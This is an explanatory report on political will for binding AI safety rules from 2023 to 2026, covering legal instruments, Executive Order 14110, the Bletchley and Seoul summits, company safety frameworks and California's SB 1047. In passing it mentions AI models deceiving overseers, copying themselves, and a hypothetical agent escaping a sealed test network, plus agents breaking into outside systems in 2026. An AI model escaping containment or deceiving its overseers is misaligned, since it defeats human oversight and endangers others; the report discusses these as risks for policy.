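# Political will for binding AI safety rules, 2023 to 2026

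## What binding AI safety rules are and how governments can undo them

Binding AI safety rules are legal requirements that are meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence and that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties or orders. At the end of 2022, almost none existed for the most capable AI systems. Over the next four years, governments warned about such systems, then turned towards deregulation, and in 2026 moved partly back towards rules after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The effect of each shift depended a good deal on the legal form of the rules, because one official can quickly cancel some kinds, while removing others requires the agreement of two legislative chambers and a president.

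### The systems and the risk

The rules concern general-purpose AI. Australia's Department of Industry (2025), introducing the *International AI safety report 2025*, describes this as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can run a destructive command before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot can only write the command for a person to run.

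Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Such damage could result from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from humans losing control of the system. The term does not cover harms such as biased hiring software and faked photographs, which much of the world's AI law addresses.

Lawmakers have to decide which models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. They usually set a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one threshold at 10^25 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second almost four months. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the reasoning starts from scaling laws, the observation that models trained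 with more computation tend to be more capable. Lawmakers therefore use computation as a proxy for capability, which they in turn treat as a proxy for danger.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and defends it mainly because it is easy to measure. It argues that a compute threshold should identify models for closer examination but should not by itself determine whether a model is safe enough. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also notes Hooker's concern that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. A threshold can also be too high to cover any existing model. In early 2025, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure used in several American rules and proposals.

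### Six instruments, from declaration to treaty

The table ranks the main instruments by formal legal force. It uses American details because the United States has the most distinct layers and had the sharpest reversals.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Heads of government or ministers, often at a summit | Nobody | A change of position, announced or silent |
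| Voluntary commitment | A company or a state | Nobody, as such | The promiser's own decision |
| Executive order | The president | The president, over federal agencies; courts, where the order has a valid legal basis | A new order, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
| Agency rule | A federal agency, under power from Congress | The agency and the courts | A new rulemaking, a vote of Congress or a court ruling |
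| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Agencies, courts and sometimes private plaintiffs | Another statute, or a ruling that it is unconstitutional |
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | US courts, if the treaty works as domestic law; otherwise only other states | Withdrawal, in modern practice by the president alone |

Declarations and voluntary commitments can still change behaviour. Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that non-binding instruments between states may carry significant moral and political incentives to comply, though they don't change existing law. A president can make or drop such a commitment without the Senate. A company that breaks a public promise may face a consumer-protection case if the promise misled its customers, but because the offence is the deception, the company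 has a good defence if it announced its change of policy first.

An executive order is a president's written directive. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, it has the force of law only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. It does not lapse when the president leaves office, but any successor can revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contractors post a notice telling employees they need not join a union. The policy was then reversed at each of the next three changes of party in the White House. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

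Congress can cancel an order too, but it must usually overcome the veto of a president who supports the order. One study Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 per cent of executive orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to end them must then follow the statute's procedure. It did not do this for the terms of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023.

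Agency rules take longer to make and to remove. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answers them, and then waits at least another 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Repeal follows the same process, and a court can strike down the repeal if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step, so a new administration has to justify repealing a rule it inherited.

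Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. This takes a simple majority in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, and the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override the veto. The law then treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, updated in October 2026, counts 43 rules overturned under the act: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. Each of those four Congresses began as the presidency changed parties, so the rules at risk are those that an outgoing administration finishes late.

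A federal statute stays in force unless Congress passes another statute to undo it or a court finds it unconstitutional. Repeal needs majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The same requirements that make a statute hard to pass therefore make it hard to repeal. Both are easier in a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, where one party commonly controls both the government and the more powerful chamber. Opponents who cannot repeal a statute may still be able to delay its requirements, or use a budget bill that has to pass anyway to withhold money for enforcement. Congress can also displace a US state's statute with federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

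In American practice, a treaty may be easier to leave than a statute is to repeal, even though treaties look like the most solid instrument. Some treaties, called self-executing, rank equal to federal statutes. Others bind the United States towards foreign states, but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. The Constitution does not specify how to end a treaty. Mulligan traces how presidents in the twentieth century began ending treaties on their own, until unilateral termination became the norm.

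The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed one, from the European Union, which is not a member state.

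Even in force, the convention would put little direct pressure on companies that build frontier models. The convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, places the duties on states. Each state may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

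### Rules that stop a release and rules that expose it

A rule can rank high in that table without being a regulatory brake, which is a binding rule that can delay, restrict or stop the training or deployment of an AI system. Many binding rules require only that a company disclose what it has done.

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that maintains other firms' computer networks. Before release, its engineers run the agent 50 times on a sealed test network and tell it to stay inside. In three runs it finds a way out. The engineers do not know why, a fix would take months, and a competitor plans to launch a similar product in two weeks.

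Under a disclosure law, the company must publish its safety policy, report the three escapes and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It does all this accurately and releases the agent on schedule, without breaking the law. If it had hidden the result, a regulator could have fined it for the concealment, but not for the release. The law leaves the decision to release with the company, although disclosure may make customers hesitate, lead insurers to raise their prices, or give a court evidence to consider in a later case.

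A brake takes that decision away from the company in one of two ways. A statute might forbid the release of any agent that fails such a test until a regulator clears it, so the company has to wait even if no official acts. Or the statute might let a regulator halt a release it considers dangerous. Then the agent is released on schedule unless an official intervenes within the two weeks, and the company will certainly object. If the company had merely promised never to release an agent that failed a test, it could change its policy on the morning of the launch.

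The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, discretion to intervene against a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". These requests are backed by fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date the powers start to apply. Article 93 also lets the Commission take commitments that a company offers in talks over a systemic risk and make them binding by decision. This is one of the few ways a company's promise can itself become enforceable.

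### Political will and its four signs

A discretionary safeguard is only as effective as officials' willingness to use it. Political will is the readiness of those in office to enact, fund and enforce a rule, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Scholars have long distrusted the term because people tend to use it only after nothing has happened, to explain why. In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) tried to make it usable by defining it as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. They judge commitment by outward signals, such as money and credible sanctions, because nobody can observe intentions.

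*Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the UK government's website, goes further and proposes treating a failure to act as a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain from a step that nobody wants to take first. This is a fair objection to using political will as an explanation, but a weaker one to using it as a description, because one can record what officials were prepared to give up for a rule without explaining why they would not give up more.

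Political will shows in what officials say, what they enact, what budget and staff they provide, and what they enforce. Statements are the easiest to make, although a promise made before a large audience is harder to abandon. An enacted law shows that enough people with the power to block it chose not to, and its penalties show roughly how serious they were. Other programs compete for the same money and staff every year. Enforcement is usually the hardest, because it sets officials against a specific company with lawyers, employees and allies in the legislature.

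The signs often conflict, partly because different people control them. A minister gives the speech, a legislature passes the law, a finance ministry or budget committee sets the funding, and an agency chooses its cases. A regulator can pursue an AI company under a decades-old consumer law while the legislature passes nothing new. Sometimes the conflict is deliberate. Post and colleagues say that a popular way to undermine a policy is to approve it without adequate funding, and they point to anti-corruption bodies around the world that lack the money or powers to fight corruption. Studying a problem at great length gives a similar illusion of action. Both let politicians take credit for acting while avoiding most of the burden.

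A government may also grant legal powers before it provides the staff and budget to enforce them. In May 2026, three months before the EU's enforcement powers began, Christoph described an EU office with some of the most far-reaching powers any government had claimed over frontier AI, but only a small unit for the riskiest models. He cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The staffing plan therefore gave reason to doubt the strong political will that the statute suggested.

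### Late 2022

There was little evidence of political will by any of the four signs when OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chatbot, on 30 November 2022. No government had a binding rule aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. In the United States, the White House had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October, covering matters such as discrimination and privacy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was drafting a voluntary risk-management framework for companies. The US government had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China that month. Those controls were binding, but they were meant to limit China's military and computing power. The British government had proposed in July that existing regulators apply a set of principles to AI, with no new statute. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The Commission's draft of April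 2021 sorted systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no category for general-purpose models. China had enforceable rules on recommendation algorithms and had just issued more on synthetic media, both largely concerned with what people see and share online. No country had a public body whose main job was to test frontier models for dangerous abilities until the United Kingdom set one up a year later.

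## 2023: Washington and Bletchley put frontier AI risk on the agenda

The year's first call for regulation to slow AI development came from outside government. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new AI regulators, official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, independent audits, and liability for harm. The news site The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The institute eventually counted more than 31,000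 signatures.

No leading laboratory paused, and no government ordered one to. A laboratory that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, so the letter called for a pause by "all key actors", but it did not explain how anyone would check that they had all stopped. Its less dramatic requests had more success, and seven months later tracking large models and computing clusters was American policy.

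### The May hearing and the extinction statement

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery, IBM's head of privacy and trust, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and critic of current AI methods. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass set tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts to audit the results. Marcus wanted a safety review before any widespread release, like the one American drug regulators conduct, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

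Both proposals would have required a company to get clearance before release. Altman's written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was looser, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. Those are very different laws, because a licensing agency can refuse permission, while a register may only tell officials that a model exists.

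The law firm Pillsbury counted the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed this approach. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and thought existing regulators could act sooner than a new one. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Durbin warned that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and it passed no licensing law that year.

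Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence warning, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. Because the statement proposed no policy, people could sign it even if they disagreed about which measures to take. It made the risk respectable to discuss in government but did not commit the signatories' companies to any action.

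### Two objections

Some researchers thought the warnings drew attention away from harm already happening. The pause letter's list of supporting research began with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter, the four publicly rejected it. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that regulators should make those companies open and accountable. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in the center's press release that society had to deal with both kinds of risk, and that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19.

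The official texts of 2023 mostly support Hendrycks. The July commitments covered bias and privacy, the October executive order devoted whole principles to workers, consumers and civil rights, and the new British institute planned to test for discrimination as well as weapons knowledge. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because officials could still spend their time on only one of the problems a document mentions. The two camps were also closer on remedies than their quarrel suggested, since both wanted outsiders to be able to hold AI companies to account.

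The other objection was about the large companies' motives. A licence costs a large company little relative to its revenue and may keep a small competitor out altogether. By October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were accusing large AI companies of promoting fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their rivals. Altman had offered one reply in May, that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI (GeekWire, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, 2023).

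The threshold protects small companies only while they stay small. A challenger trying to catch up would have to cross it and pass the tests, and Altman had promised to send the Senate OpenAI's own list of suitable tests. But the large companies did not act together. IBM opposed a new agency, and Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. Meta also had commercial reasons to resist a licence for releases, because it published the weights of its main language models for others to use. Everyone in the dispute had an interest in its outcome, but those interests do not show whether a licence would have made a dangerous release less likely.

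### July: eight promises

With no statute in prospect, the White House asked for promises. On 21 July, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. They would:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming;
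- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- label AI-generated sound and images;
- publish each major model's abilities and limits;
- research risks to society;
- and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

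The White House put the first two commitments under the heading of ensuring that products are safe before release. In the full text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, the companies agreed to test their models and publish the results, but not to hold back a model that did badly. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful overall than any then released, so they didn't cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

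EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (EPIC, 2023) that promises were not enough and that nobody had said how to hold the companies to them. Later evidence supports the second point. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, which had joined only in July 2024. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

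A zero for weight security means only that the researchers found no public proof that a company guarded its weights. Just one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models at all. The high scores don't show that the promises changed anything either, since OpenAI might have done most of the same work without them. More importantly, the researchers carefully reviewed two years of public records and could not establish whether the companies had kept their word, because nobody had set up a way to check.

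The companies said they meant the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming.

### Executive Order 14110

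President Biden signed the order on 30 October. Much of it directed federal agencies to write guidance on subjects from health care to hiring. The rules for frontier models are in section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and demand information about it from companies. Wilfully refusing such a demand can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

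The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. The definition still covered models with safeguards, which was sensible because users often find ways round safeguards.

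Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, compute thresholds stood in for that definition:

| What the company has | Interim threshold | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights, test results |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
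| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the general limit. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of that speed, so the job would take about a month. The cluster would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best available for training in 2023. At its theoretical maximum, it could reach the biological limit in 17 minutes. The order gives no reason for setting that limit a thousand times lower, but biological models were far smaller than language models, and one trained on genetic sequences might help to design a pathogen even if it could not produce text.

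No known model had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the words about intent were important because they let Commerce ask about a training run that a company was still planning. The company had to describe how it protected the run and the finished weights from sophisticated attackers, and who owned and held those weights. It also had to submit its red-team results and describe what it had done to improve them.

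The rule on tests had a gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software flaws, influence operations and self-replication, so a company that had not tested for one of these had no result to report.

More importantly, section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop a release. If a company's tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the company had to tell Commerce and list any measures it had taken. It could then release the model without breaching the section. The Secretary could appeal to the company or look for another law to use. Customers and insurers who might have hesitated would not necessarily learn of the result, because the section did not require anyone to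 publish it. The order adopted the threshold and tests Altman had proposed but not the licence. Biden had little choice about leaving it out, since Congress had given no president a general power to license AI models.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This provision used emergency economic powers and targeted foreign hackers.

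### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, ministers met at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The declaration says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", a warning that hardly any government was giving a year earlier. It names misuse and loss of control as causes, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

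The Bletchley Declaration created no enforceable obligations, and a country could honour all of it without passing a law. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate, support a network of safety research and keep talking. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous abilities. Governments will act "as appropriate", may differ according to "national circumstances", and should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The signatories also said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which was the closest they came to a firm commitment.

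This weak wording probably made such wide agreement possible. On the second day, a smaller group turned from the existence of the risk to the testing of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It does not list China. The summit also commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, which grew into the *International AI safety report*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) specified that Bengio's report would make no policy recommendations.

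The more lasting product of that week was two public bodies. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November and made permanent a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in the year. Its founding paper pointed out that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. The institute would run its own tests of whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, harm society, or do things such as deceive their overseers or copy themselves. It would also test for weak safeguards.

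The same paper limited the institute's role. The institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Companies would share information with it voluntarily. One can defend this as a first step, because regulators who do not understand a technology will write bad rules for it, and laboratories may show more to an institute that cannot fine them. But companies could also refuse a test or ignore its results.

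The American institute was similar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not police companies. The institute would develop standards and tests, evaluate advanced models, and support the work the executive order had given to Commerce. Neither institute had its own statute, so a later government could rename, redirect or close it without the legislature's approval.

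### What became binding

Political will produced very little binding law in 2023. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the only new binding duty aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models was the reporting requirement in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, but it was not yet law.

In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said that agencies had completed on schedule every action the order required within 270 days. That is a better record than many executive orders have, and it suggests that the concern was more than talk. Still, the political will of 2023 had not been put to a hard test, because officials gave up little by adopting these measures. Leading companies had asked for regulation, and the measures did not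 delay any of their products.

The reporting duty also never became a final regulation, which would have taken longer to undo than the order. Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required regular reports from developers of the largest models, but did not finish it before the administration changed. The duty therefore still depended on the order, which the *U.S. Code*'s note to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records as revoked on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office.

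## 2024: Company pledges at Seoul and the veto of California's safety bill

In 2024, AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to hold back models that did badly in testing, a promise absent from the White House commitments of 2023. California's legislature tried to write a similar rule into law. On 21 May, the British and South Korean governments announced the companies' pledges, and the California Senate voted 32 to 1 for Senate Bill 1047, which would have banned the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

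### The promise at Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists 16 signatories. The White House's first seven signatories were all American, but seven of those at Seoul were from other countries: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Zhipu.ai (China), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). The nine American companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later.

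Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. If no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish these commitments in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

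Suppose a company's threshold is a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. Testers find that a new model does this, engineers add filters, and the testers get past them. If nothing else works, the company has promised to shelve the model. But the company chose the threshold, and it decides whether the tests were fair and whether the filters are good enough. The text calls for input from home governments only "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no enforcer or penalty.

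Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed at Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shared thresholds would have limited companies' freedom to choose their own. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let officials test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The British government still showed little interest in mandatory rules. When a reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* asked the responsible department about them, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

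### The pledges up to 2026

By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute among the others without one in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM and Samsung had published documents on AI governance or safety, but METR did not count these as frameworks for severe risks.

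The other 12 companies published frameworks as promised, but mostly in vague terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. A company may also do more than it writes down.

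The wording on pauses is a bigger problem, because most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would decide. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together. An outsider could not tell from such a framework which model the company would refuse to release.

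Before Seoul, Anthropic had already gone further than most companies. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tied each level of capability to safeguards that had to be ready first. The policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports, some outside review, and recommendations for the industry as a whole.

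Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. This argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company said that competition had since grown and that the agreement on risks it had hoped for had not come about. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now put no value on any laboratory's safety commitments.

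It is harder to say whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul pledge. The Seoul text lets a company's approach "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly, and Anthropic did explain it. But the strongest promise in the text was not to deploy a model above the threshold, and it is hard to call dropping that promise a change of approach. Nobody has the authority to settle the question. Anthropic's reasoning also supports a binding rule, because a law that stopped every developer at the same point would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

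### How SB 1047 would have worked

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. No known model had passed the main threshold, so the bill would have applied first to future models.

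The bill targeted "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

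Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down fully. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies the developer controlled, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy.

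The bill required the developer to test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The developer could not release the model, or use it for much beyond testing, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported dangers.

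The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies, so the frameworks promised at Seoul would have been relevant.

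The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, even before any harm had occurred. Together with the ban on unreasonable risk, this gave the state a way to stop a dangerous release, but only if someone acted in time. In the earlier example, a company's network-maintenance agent escapes from its test network two weeks before launch. If the escapes demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, the company would have to report them within three days, leaving the attorney general about eleven days to persuade a judge. If the company decided that the escapes did not raise that risk, the attorney general might not learn of them until after the launch, unless an employee spoke up.

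### Supporters and opponents

By August the bill was weaker than the version the Senate had passed in May. The main changes, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), were that legislators removed a planned Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page.

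The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum". They pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) that it required no licence or permission and left companies to assess their own risks. Elon Musk gave the bill cautious support. Anthropic (2024) told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The company still disliked the power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred. It also doubted that Congress would act in time.

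Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote in a letter that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level. This was consistent with its chief executive's request to the Senate 15 months earlier for a federal licensing agency, but no such agency existed, and the letter pointed instead to Executive Order 14110, the voluntary commitments and some bills in Congress. The order gave nobody the power to stop a release, and the Republican Party had promised the month before to repeal it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) also cited the voluntary commitments as part of a better, national approach. The White House had meant those commitments to lead to regulation, but business groups were now using them to argue against regulation by California.

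Some opponents exaggerated what the bill would do. The startup investor Y Combinator suggested that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that the earlier draft instead punished perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

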